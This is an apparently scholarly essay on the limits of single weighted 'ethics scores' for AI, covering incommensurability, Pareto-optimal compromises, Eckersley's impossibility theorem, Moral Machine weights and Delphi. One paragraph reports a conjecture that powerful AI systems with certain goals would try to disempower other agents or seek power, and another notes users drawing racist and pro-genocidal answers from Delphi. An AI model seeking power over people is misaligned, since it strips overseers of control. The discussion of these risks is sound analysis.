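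Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. A single score can't represent such a pair, however a designer calculates it, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

This is different from saying that two values have no common unit. In a New Statesman column, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang complains that AI treats values like lengths or weights, although the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn child have no shared scale. But people can often rank options without one. Wang points out that nobody finds it hard to choose between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, even though they serve very different values.

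*Human in the Loop!* makes Chang's more important claim, which is that in hard choices two options can be "on a par". Such options are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Careers as a physician and an architect could be like this. Parity differs from uncertainty, complete incomparability and vagueness. Chang thinks nothing about the options themselves rules out tossing a coin in those three cases, but something does when the options are on a par.

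*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, by Cheng, reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that AI design rests on two mistakes about values. One is to use proxies that don't themselves describe anything of value, such as a job applicant's similarity to current staff. The other is to weight several criteria and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable, which assumes that every option must be better than, worse than or equal to every other. In a hard choice, Chang says, people can commit themselves to one option and so make it the better one for them. For example, by committing to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with. A score calculated beforehand can at most predict that commitment.

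Wang accepts that hard choices exist but doubts some of the conclusions Chang draws from them. Ordinary computer programs have made decisions for people for decades without recognising hard choices, and few people have objected. A self-driving car can't stop to consult someone whenever two routes are on a par. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

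If both options are acceptable, using a score to pick one may do little harm once, but repeated use is more worrying. Suppose a university often has two applicants on a par for its last place, one with better grades and one with more musical talent. With a coin toss, each kind of applicant would get the place about half the time, but with a fixed weighting, the one with better grades could get it every year.

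Defenders of scores can reply that refusing to rank options can cause problems too. Call the student's original chance to fight A, the slightly improved version A+, and staying at home B. If he accepts any swap where the new option isn't worse, he could swap A+ for B and then B for A, leaving him with something clearly worse than A+. Following a fixed score would prevent this. But he could also avoid it by remembering what he gave up and refusing anything worse, so consistency doesn't require a complete ranking.

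### Working backwards from choices to weights

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, accepts that people find some values incommensurable but tries to recover the weights their choices imply. Suppose a car has to decide whether an object in the road is a pedestrian or an empty bag. If it were slightly more cautious, it would brake for 2 more of every 100 pedestrians and 1 more of every 100 bags. If 1 object in 100 is a pedestrian, in every 10,000 objects it would miss 2 fewer pedestrians but make 99 more needless stops. Designers who think the current setting is exactly right are treating a missed pedestrian as about 50 times as bad as a needless stop.

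The same setting implies different weights elsewhere. In a city where 1 object in 10 is a pedestrian, the extra caution would prevent 20 missed pedestrians but cause 90 needless stops. Anyone who still thinks the setting is right is treating a missed pedestrian as only 4.5 times as bad as a needless stop. Bontempi makes this point with a car trained in the Arizona desert and then driven in Naples. The point matters to anyone who buys a system designed for another place.

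The method assumes that whoever accepts the car's behaviour is minimising a weighted sum, but Chang and Wang deny that people do this in hard choices. Someone who chooses Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it after more thought. Wang notes that the record of the choice looks the same in all three cases. The weights Bontempi recovers describe how a system behaves but may not describe anyone's values.

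### Is the problem only vagueness?

The philosopher John Broome thinks that apparent incommensurability is really vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and some men are borderline cases. Similarly, if the student's chance to fight improved in tiny steps, from hopeless to magnificent, staying at home would clearly be better at first and fighting would clearly be better at the end. In between, Broome thinks, it would be neither clearly true nor clearly false that fighting is better.

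Chang would say that throughout the middle stretch it is false that either option is better. Broome replies by considering an option on the blurred upper edge of that stretch, where it would be false that staying at home is better but not quite false that fighting is better. He argues that this advantage is enough to make fighting better, which contradicts the assumption that the option is on the edge. He concludes that the whole middle stretch must be vague. Several philosophers deny that the advantage is enough, because one claim may be slightly closer to true than another without being true.

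If Broome is right, fixed weightings look more acceptable. Chang agrees that when a concept is vague, people may arbitrarily make it more precise, and choosing weights is one way to do that. But many other weightings would be just as legitimate. Wang borrows a model from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which options are incommensurable if reasonable ways of weighing the values rank them differently. Suppose any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the first value is reasonable, and the rest goes to the second:

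| Option | First value | Second value | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 6 | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| A, slightly improved | 8.2 | 3 | 5.08 | 6.12 |
| A, greatly improved | 9 | 3 | 5.40 | 6.60 |

The slight improvement leaves the disagreement in place, as in the student's case, and the great improvement ends it. A designer who used only the weights 0.6 and 0.4 would never learn that the choice between A and B was close. Neither Chang nor Broome would call that weighting the single correct one. To call it that, a designer would have to believe that every hard choice has a right answer that people just don't know. Wang notes that only a minority of philosophers hold this view.

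### When a reason changes sides

Ross assumed that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, even when something else outweighs it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a consideration can lose its force in a different context, or even count the other way. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but if you then learn that your friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to return it to your friend. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse.

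A fixed weight on pleasure can't be positive in one case and negative in another. The simplest solution is to describe the value more carefully. A designer could count only innocent pleasure and keep its weight fixed. Ross did something similar in *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939), where, as Skelton notes, his list of goods includes other people's innocent pleasure.

Another way is to let the weights depend on the context, c:

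S = w1(c)·v1 + w2(c)·v2

This works for MedEthEx with its original ratings. If the weights stay at 1.1 on avoiding harm and 0.6 on doing good, and the weight on autonomy is 1 when a refusal isn't fully autonomous and 3 when it is, the weighted sum gives the right answer in all 18 cases. The weighting is no longer fixed, because the same weights don't apply to every case. The score is still fixed, because identical cases always get the same number, and anyone can read the rule that sets the weights. A chatbot's reward model may also vary its trade-offs with context in a way that is fixed once training is over, but nobody can read the rule.

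There is also no fixed score if someone chooses the weights case by case, without a rule. The number then only records a decision made by other means and no longer constrains it. When each of two options is better on a different value, some weights favour the first and others the second. A bank could therefore refuse one applicant and approve an identical one, then produce a weighted sum to justify each decision.

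Dancy doubts that anyone can list in advance every feature that might change the force of a reason. If he is right, any written rule for the weights will sometimes be wrong. This matters more when the cases are more varied. The designers of MedEthEx could check all 18 cases by hand, which isn't possible for a chatbot because its designers can't foresee every request.

### The balanced option that no weights select

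A robot that looks after an elderly man at home could leave him unmonitored, monitor him constantly, or check on him at agreed times. These options might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) respectively, where the first number is for privacy and the second for safety. The agreed checks are Pareto-optimal, since neither of the other options does better on one value without doing worse on the other. They may also be what most people would choose.

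Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. No weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks the (4, 4) option first. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme options always scores at least 5. Vamplew and colleagues' example of safety and speed had the same structure, and the problem is general. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) sets out the relevant theorems. If every weight is positive, the best option under a weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal option is only guaranteed to be the best under some weighted sum when the set of possible results has a suitable shape, without dents.

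In this example, the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), and the agreed checks lie below it. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the term "unsupported" for Pareto-optimal points that no weighted sum can select. If the checks scored (6, 6), they would lie above the line, and equal weights would select them.

A defender of weighted sums could point out that tossing a coin between the two extremes would average 5 on each value, which is better than 4. This is a good argument if averages are what matter, as they might be over thousands of minor choices. It is less convincing for one elderly man, who would end up with either no privacy or no protection.

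Other single-number formulas do select the balanced option. Scoring each option by the lower of its two ratings gives 0, 0 and 4, so the checks win. *Divide and Learn* (2026) describes a more flexible formula, Chebyshev scalarisation. It measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and takes the largest result as the option's score, with the lowest score winning. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are 0.5 each, the extremes score 5 and the checks score 3. The checks win only if the weight on privacy is between 0.375 and 0.625, so a designer still has to choose weights.

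Using the minimum score also has faults. It ranks (4, 4) above (100, 3.9), and it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, although the second is better on safety and no worse on privacy.

Agents trained with a Chebyshev score may also fail to find compromises that the score could in theory select. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested learning agents in a game where a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasure is further away. Across 11 sets of weights, agents using a weighted sum found two of the game's 10 Pareto-optimal solutions, the nearest treasure and the furthest, and agents using a Chebyshev score found three. A method that keeps the values separate found nine. In a second game, where the agents collect three kinds of object, those using the weighted sum found three more solutions than those using the Chebyshev score.

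De Weer and colleagues also describe setting a limit on every value except one and then maximizing that one. If the robot must score at least 4 on safety, the most private option left is the agreed checks. With the right limits, this method can reach every Pareto-optimal option. But if a limit is too strict, there may be no options left. Requiring a safety score above 10, for example, would rule out all three.

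### Prohibitions and strict priorities

Some people hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Suppose a system uses a weighted sum that subtracts 1,000 for killing someone and adds 1 for each life saved. The system would then permit killing one person to save 1,001. A larger penalty only raises the number of lives required, and no finite penalty can rule out killing if the benefits can grow without limit.

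As with the balanced option, a different formula can solve the problem. Let b be the total benefit of an act. Permitted acts score b/(1 + b), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and forbidden acts score −1. More benefit always raises a permitted act's score, but no amount of benefit makes a forbidden act score higher than a permitted one.

The prohibition weakens when acts carry risk. Suppose one act is certainly permitted and has a benefit of 1, so it scores 0.5. Another has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone and otherwise has a benefit of 9. Its average score is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01, or about 0.88, so the system chooses it. A designer could forbid every act that might kill someone, but then a self-driving car could never move, as Geisslinger and colleagues pointed out.

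Strict priority is harder to capture. Ross was flexible about duties, but he thought no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. Skelton finds this implausible, because preventing an enormous amount of pain seems worth a small loss of virtue. A designer who wanted to follow Ross could still use a single number if virtue comes in whole steps. The score could be the level of virtue plus p/(1 + p), where p is the amount of pleasure. Because p/(1 + p) is always less than 1, pleasure can never add a full step.

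If virtue can vary by any amount, however small, no single score can always rank more virtue above any amount of pleasure. Each level of virtue would need its own stretch of the number line, with room for different amounts of pleasure, and these stretches couldn't overlap. Every stretch would contain at least one fraction. But there are more possible levels of virtue than fractions, so the stretches can't all fit. Software avoids this problem because it stores only a limited number of levels. The smallest difference in virtue it records would then outweigh any amount of pleasure, which strengthens Skelton's objection.

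### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have fixed objective functions at all. An objective function ranks every possible outcome, as an ethics score does. The argument relies on population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that several attractive conditions on such comparisons can't all be true. Eckersley gives a simple version with four conditions:

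- **Quality:** some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion:** for any well-off group, there is a larger group of badly off people such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same low welfare, slightly above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and all its members are better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
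- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.

The example below uses invented numbers to show the conflict:

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | – |
| Q: those 1,000 at 101, plus 1 million at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 | At least as good, by dominance addition |
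| R: 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
| S: 1,001,000 people at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

S must therefore be better than P. But the quality condition implies that P is at least as good as S, because a welfare of 3 is very low. No ranking can satisfy all four conditions. A score based on total welfare violates the quality condition, and one based on average welfare violates dominance addition.

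Eckersley considers several ways out. One is to mix the two measures, for example by adding 50,000 times the average to the total. P then beats S by 5.1 million to about 3.2 million. But if S had ten times as many people, it would score about 30.2 million and win. Having the system learn its objective from human feedback doesn't help, since any complete ranking it learns must still break one of the conditions. A designer could reject a condition, and some philosophers do reject the quality condition. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so deeply about it.

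Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead. One version is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons must then be uncertain. If only the comparison between P and S were uncertain, the other three would still imply that S is better, which would remove the uncertainty.

The other version gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one condition therefore has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken. With n conditions in the cycle, this minimum is 1/n.

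An uncertain system still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. It could also do nothing or choose at random, though Eckersley admits that none of the possible responses is ideal. If the system instead picks the option with the highest expected score, it is using a fixed weighting again. For example, if it gives 70 per cent probability to one scoring formula and 30 per cent to another, it maximises 0.7 times the first score plus 0.3 times the second. Uncertainty only makes a difference if the system responds to it in some other way, such as by asking for help.

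Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems whose goals are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that systems with uncertain goals will do so only if those agents threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved. The second is doubtful because money and power are useful for most goals, so a system that is uncertain which goal is right might seek them.

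The population theorem matters most for decisions that affect who will exist, such as how to fund fertility treatment. A lender choosing among the same 1,000 applicants never has to compare P with S. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among other values and points to impossibility results about fairness. For example, if two groups repay loans at different rates, a given risk score generally can't correspond to the same chance of repayment in both groups if each kind of mistake is also equally common in both. A lender can still use a fixed score but must choose which of these forms of fairness to give up.

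## Who sets the weights, and whose morality do they record?

A lender who has to give up one form of fairness can choose alone, ask an expert, survey the public or hold a vote. All four methods produce weights, but the weights alone don't show which method was used. Aijaz and colleagues simply suggested a weight of 0.8 for consequences, while Geisslinger's weight of 0.53 for overall risk is an average from 247 people.

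Designers who choose the weights themselves know the system and can explain their reasons. But the people affected have no say, and skill at building software does not imply good moral judgement. In the 2020 loan network, for example, the designers' own rules favoured mothers over fathers.

### Comparing values two at a time

It is easier for most people to say whether autonomy matters more than trust, and roughly how much more, than to say that autonomy deserves 26 per cent of the weight in a decision. The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, turns such comparisons into weights. *ff4ERA* (2025), a framework for assessing ethical risk, uses a "fuzzy" version in which each answer covers a range. For example, "moderately more important" means about three times as important but includes anything from two to four times.

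The framework's example is a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine, almost the same dilemma MedEthEx dealt with. The robot must consider three risks: physical harm, violating the patient's autonomy and losing her trust. Each row below shows how many times as important one risk is as each of the others, using the midpoint of each range.

| | Physical harm | Autonomy | Trust | Geometric mean | Weight |
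|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Autonomy | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Trust | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three numbers. Each weight is one of these means divided by their total, 3.87. The full ranges give almost the same weights (0.63, 0.26 and 0.11).

The published weights are 0.573, 0.282 and 0.145, because the paper contains arithmetic mistakes. For example, it gives the middle value of the geometric mean for autonomy as 1.15 instead of 1. The mistakes affect the final scores, which multiply each risk's level by its weight and by how certain the system is about it:

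| Risk | Level | Certainty | Published score | Score with corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 28.25 | 31.0 |
| Autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 4.57 | 4.3 |
| Trust | 65 | 0.525 | 4.95 | 3.7 |

Physical harm comes first either way, but autonomy and trust change places.

The method also checks whether the expert's answers fit together. This expert rated physical harm three times as important as autonomy, and autonomy three times as important as trust. Physical harm should then be nine times as important as trust, but the expert said five. The consistency ratio measures such gaps, and a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable. *ff4ERA* reports 0.69, calls the judgements inconsistent and uses the weights anyway. The correct ratio is about 0.03, so the expert's answers were consistent enough. But the check only tests whether an expert's answers agree with each other, so someone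 who thought trust far more important than a patient's life could still pass it.

For simplicity, the designers used a hypothetical expert in this example. They propose averaging the answers when there are several experts, but this can produce badly wrong weights. Suppose one expert thinks physical harm is five times as important as autonomy, and another thinks the reverse. The two risks should get equal weight. But the average of 5 and 1/5 is 2.6, which gives physical harm 72 per cent of the weight shared by these two risks. If the designers had listed autonomy first, autonomy would have got the 72 per cent. A geometric mean avoids this, because the square root of 5 × 1/5 is 1, which weights the two risks equally.

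Multiplying by certainty is also a moral choice. Of two equally serious risks, the one assessed with less certainty gets the lower score, although a careful nurse might worry more about that one.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which describes a similar method, recommends looking for ethical risks instead of studying the theories that explain why something is ethical. This is sensible advice for listing dangers, but anyone who rates physical harm three times as important as autonomy has taken a side in a dispute between those theories, even if they have never studied them.

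### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine, an online game MIT researchers launched in 2016, asked the public instead. Each screen showed a self-driving car that couldn't avoid an accident, and the player chose between two outcomes. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) lists the nine contrasts the game tested, including people against pets, passengers against pedestrians, more lives against fewer, the young against the elderly, and people of high social status against people of low status.

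Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, using about 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. On the whole, players preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. But countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and much stronger in the Southern group, which includes most of Latin America. The Southern group also had a weaker preference for people over pets. A single worldwide weight on youth would therefore be too high for the Eastern group and too low for the Southern group.

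The sample of forty million decisions is large but not representative. The players had chosen to play, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Every outcome was also certain, so the game provides no evidence about how people would distribute risk, which is what Geisslinger's survey measured and what a car has to do.

Some of the preferences shouldn't be programmed into a car even if everyone shared them. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex, and the Munich planner uses neither.

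Noothigattu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, used the answers of 1.3 million players to build what they called a voting-based system for ethical decision making. The system first estimates how much weight each player gives to each feature of an accident, such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It then averages the players' weights, so the "vote" produces one fixed set of weights, like those that designers choose by hand. In a new dilemma, the car chooses the outcome with the highest weighted sum.

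Averaging weights can also overrule the majority. Suppose that, under their own weights, two voters rate swerving 0.2 points higher than staying on course, and a third rates it 1 point lower. On average, swerving scores 0.2 points lower, so the car stays on course although two of the three voters would swerve. This may be right if the third voter cares more, but the size of a voter's weights partly reflects how predictably that person answered, which is a poor measure of how much they care.

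### When majorities go in circles

A designer could take majority votes between pairs of options instead. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla have to decide what a care robot should put first:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Safety | Privacy | Company |
| Bob | Privacy | Company | Safety |
| Carla | Company | Safety | Privacy |

Ann and Carla prefer safety to privacy. Ann and Bob prefer privacy to company. But Bob and Carla prefer company to safety, so the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can match them, because safety would have to score higher than privacy, privacy higher than company, and company higher than safety.

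Whoever runs the meeting can then choose the winner by setting the order of the votes. If the group first votes between safety and privacy, safety wins and then loses to company. If it first votes between privacy and company, privacy wins and then loses to safety.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that the problem isn't limited to majority votes. When people can rank three or more options in any order, no method can always combine their rankings into a consistent group ranking without breaking one of Arrow's conditions, for example by letting one person's preferences always decide or by letting a third option affect how the group ranks two others. The theorem also limits the voting agents that Ecoffet and Lehman tested.

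This doesn't make a shared ethics score impossible. The theorem covers only methods that start from rankings, and people can give ratings instead. Suppose the three voters rate each option from 0 to 10:

| Voter | Safety | Privacy | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Carla | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 16 |

Safety wins, and there is no cycle. But adding the ratings assumes that Bob's 10 represents the same strength of preference as Ann's. If Bob's preferences are twice as strong as this assumes, his ratings should be 0, 20 and 12, and privacy wins with 26. Expected choiceworthiness had the same problem with comparing units across moral theories. A designer who sets the weights alone also avoids cycles, but is then what Arrow called a dictator.

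Cycles also can't arise when the options lie along a single scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. Suppose the public has to set one weight, on fairness, and the rest goes to avoiding harm. If Ann's ideal is 0.2, Bob's is 0.4 and Carla's is 0.9, then Bob's 0.4 beats any other proposal by at least two votes to one. Using the middle value also discourages exaggeration. If the group used the average, 0.5, Carla could raise it to 0.53 by pretending to want 1.0, but the same lie would leave the middle value at 0.4. With three or more values, there are at least two weights to set, and cycles can return. A public vote on weights is therefore most reliable when it settles one trade-off at a time.

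### Delphi and its critics

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained the language model Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations, without anybody setting or voting on weights. Delphi labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Any trade-off between, say, honesty and kindness is hidden in its network parameters, much as it is in a reward model.

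The judgements came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which the researchers compiled from existing datasets. They tested Delphi on situations from the Norm Bank that it hadn't seen in training. The figures below include comparisons from a later version of the paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

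| Model | Agreement with the crowd's labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi, trained on 0.1% of the data | 86.9% |
| Delphi, full version | 92.8% |

Jiang and colleagues take the gap between Delphi and the other models as evidence that developers need to teach morality explicitly. But a few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, and Delphi needed fewer than 2,000 to overtake GPT-4. Some of Delphi's lead probably comes from having learned how these particular crowdworkers tend to answer, rather than from better moral judgement.

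The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and visitors soon found ways to get absurd answers from it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi answered that spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children was reasonable, spending $15,000 or even $15 million was okay, and spending $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors also drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. The website carried a disclaimer within days, and later required users to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

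The strongest criticism was about the project's aim rather than these mistakes. The researchers had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it recorded what people think without endorsing it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that answers moral questions can't be merely descriptive, because a moral judgement is about how things ought to be.

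They also objected to treating the average opinion as correct. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Averaging works there because anyone can check the ox's weight, but moral opinions have no such check, and majorities have supported slavery and persecuted gay people. If Delphi had been trained on the views of an earlier century, it would have marked an abolitionist's answers as errors.

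The data raised further doubts. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", though it is unwise but hardly immoral. The crowdworkers were mostly white Americans, and much of the material came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Talat and colleagues pointed out that collecting more diverse opinions wouldn't solve the problem. A description of a society should include conflicting views, but a system that gives one verdict has to suppress some of them.

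Their last complaint was that nobody in particular is responsible for Delphi's answers, so nobody has to justify them. Crowdworkers can defend or change their own opinions, but they have no control over what a model trained on those opinions will conclude about a new case. In a later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extended these criticisms to any model that turns text into moral verdicts and called such models unsafe regardless of their accuracy.

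When Jiang and colleagues revised their paper, they added a philosopher, Regina Rini, as a co-author and a section replying to possible objections, including that generating ethical judgements reinforces norms. The 2025 version is more careful still. It describes Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of US participants, and the 92.8 per cent as agreement with crowdworkers' labels, whereas the earlier version called it the rate of correct judgements. The researchers say they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and they admit that Delphi is biased and encodes little knowledge of other cultures.

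Jiang and colleagues still defend learning from examples, for two reasons. Abstract principles are hard for computers to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Starting from many people's judgements also leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They borrow the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's considered moral judgements. Rawls later argued that ethics must use principles to correct common prejudices as well as judgements to test principles. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and include two experiments that combine Delphi with top-down rules.

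This answers the complaint that they had presented popular opinion as moral truth, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about verdicts. Delphi would be describing opinion if its output were "most of the people surveyed thought this wrong", but its output is "it's wrong". In a follow-up study, a team that included some of Delphi's makers used it to steer agents in text games towards social norms, so its predictions directly affected what the agents did. The 2025 version still calls the Norm Bank a textbook for teaching machines morality, even though its compilers don't endorse the opinions it records.

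But Talat and colleagues go too far in objecting to every such model. A hospital could use one to find out where its staff's views differ from its patients', and leave the decisions to people.

### Can anyone mark the answers?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no dataset, however good, could test whether a system is ethical. A benchmark needs a set of cases and a way to compare a system's answers with the right ones. Moral dilemmas can't provide right answers, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories. The Moral Machine's data only show what people prefer. Researchers who treat a benchmark as a test of ethics are therefore assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Many philosophers reject that view. Error theorists, for example, think all moral claims are false, and emotivists think they express feelings and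 are neither true nor false.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that without moral facts, a benchmark's data could record only preferences or conventions, and researchers would be measuring something other than ethics. They consider the objection that a benchmark might work anyway, since an image classifier can learn to recognise unicorns although none exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns do exist and people agree about what they show.

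If moral realism is true, the argument is much weaker, because a fact can be tested for even when people disagree about it. Doctors sometimes disagree about an X-ray, but a benchmark with imperfect labels can still expose a bad diagnostic program. A realist could also test only cases that almost nobody disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. A system that failed these cases would be dangerous, though one that passed might still handle hard cases badly.

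LaCroix and Luccioni's second argument here is that the world contains endless rare cases, which no dataset can fully cover, and that a mistake in one of them may do serious harm. That is a good reason not to certify a system as ethical because it passed a test. But tests for driving and medical diagnosis can't cover every case either, and they are still useful. The argument therefore shows that a benchmark can't guarantee ethical behaviour, but not that it can't measure any.

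The first argument also doesn't show that an ethics benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni claim only that researchers can't assume realism is true, and say they aren't trying to settle whether it is. So researchers also can't assume that there are no right answers.

Relativists think that moral claims are true or false relative to a society's standards, so they can accept agreement with a society's norms as a direct measure of ethics, as long as the benchmark names the society. LaCroix and Luccioni agree that researchers could perhaps benchmark social conventions. But a relativist would still have to explain why a few thousand online workers represent the United States, and what to do when Americans disagree.

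Another view is that the weights only need to come from a fair procedure. A council can legitimately set a speed limit of 30 km/h outside a school, even though no fact of nature makes that the correct limit, and anyone can then check whether a car obeys it. The weights in a car's planner could get their authority in the same way. An ethics benchmark would then test whether a system follows rules that the people affected had a fair chance to shape and can later change, but not whether those rules are right.

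The Moral Machine and Delphi both do badly by this standard. People who play a game or label sentences for pay aren't voting on a law, and they can't repeal the result. Talat and colleagues similarly argue that ethics depends on debate and the right to contest a decision. Geisslinger's suggestion of asking people whether they could accept a proposed setting comes closer, though 247 mostly German volunteers are not an electorate.

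### Values instead of ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers ask how well a system is aligned with a stated set of values instead of how ethical it is. They treat alignment as a problem of delegation. A person or organisation gives a task to a system, and problems arise if the system's objective differs from theirs or if one side knows something the other doesn't. They argue that because values always belong to someone, researchers would have to say whose they mean.

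This would make many claims more honest. Anyone with the data can check the claim that "Delphi agrees with these crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time", and it doesn't imply that Delphi is right that often. A bank that reported alignment with its own lending policy would also find it harder to present that as a moral achievement.

But talking about "values" instead of "ethics" doesn't settle which values a system should have. A lender who despises immigrants could own a system perfectly aligned with the lender's own values. LaCroix and Luccioni recognise this, and criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the technical side of alignment and neglecting the question of which values are appropriate. That question is an ethical one, so it raises the same disagreements about whether there is a correct answer. LaCroix and Luccioni also call values "unambiguously relative", but this is disputed,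 since some realists think that certain things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. The proposal to talk about values is still worth adopting as a rule for labelling results.

### Why companies ask for a number

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They reported that these workers struggled because ethics is hard to quantify and their companies used metrics to set goals and reward people. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Raising a problem could put their careers at risk. In such a company, an ethics score may be the only way to get a concern considered alongside revenue or user growth. The interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they explain why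 a conscientious employee might want a score without believing that it measures morality.

Companies can have worse motives. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a carmaker that does well on a benchmark built from the Moral Machine and advertises its car as more ethical than a competitor's. Buyers may trust the car more, even though the benchmark measures only agreement with the players. If the ethical choice were sometimes to sacrifice the passenger, the carmaker would have a financial reason to prefer a benchmark that always rewards protecting the passenger.

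Regulation is a newer source of demand. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and *ff4ERA* says that companies find it hard to turn these broad categories into design decisions and offers its scores as a way to do so. This is evidence that researchers expect companies to want such scores, but it doesn't show that any have bought them. The Act doesn't specify how much a patient's autonomy should count against her safety, so a company that used the framework to support its compliance would still be relying on the priorities of whichever experts it had asked.

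## What can replace a single fixed score?

The simplest alternative to a weighted sum is to keep the ratings separate. Software can rate every option on each value, discard any option that isn't Pareto-optimal, and show a person the rest. In the loan example at the start, neither loan was better on both values, so a loan officer would see all four ratings and choose between the loans.

Here the officer makes the trade-off, so no fixed weighting is needed. But two officers may make it differently, and an applicant can't look up how either will decide. The choice also gets harder as the number of values grows, because more options remain. If 100 options had random, unrelated ratings, about 5 would remain on average with two values, 14 with three and 28 with four. A self-driving car also has no time to ask a person to make the trade-off.

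Separate ratings may also overlap. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, had GPT-4o-mini rate chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for ratings from specialised scoring models. GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated each answer's general quality twice, so a person would have learned little more from both ratings than from one.

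### A limit on harm

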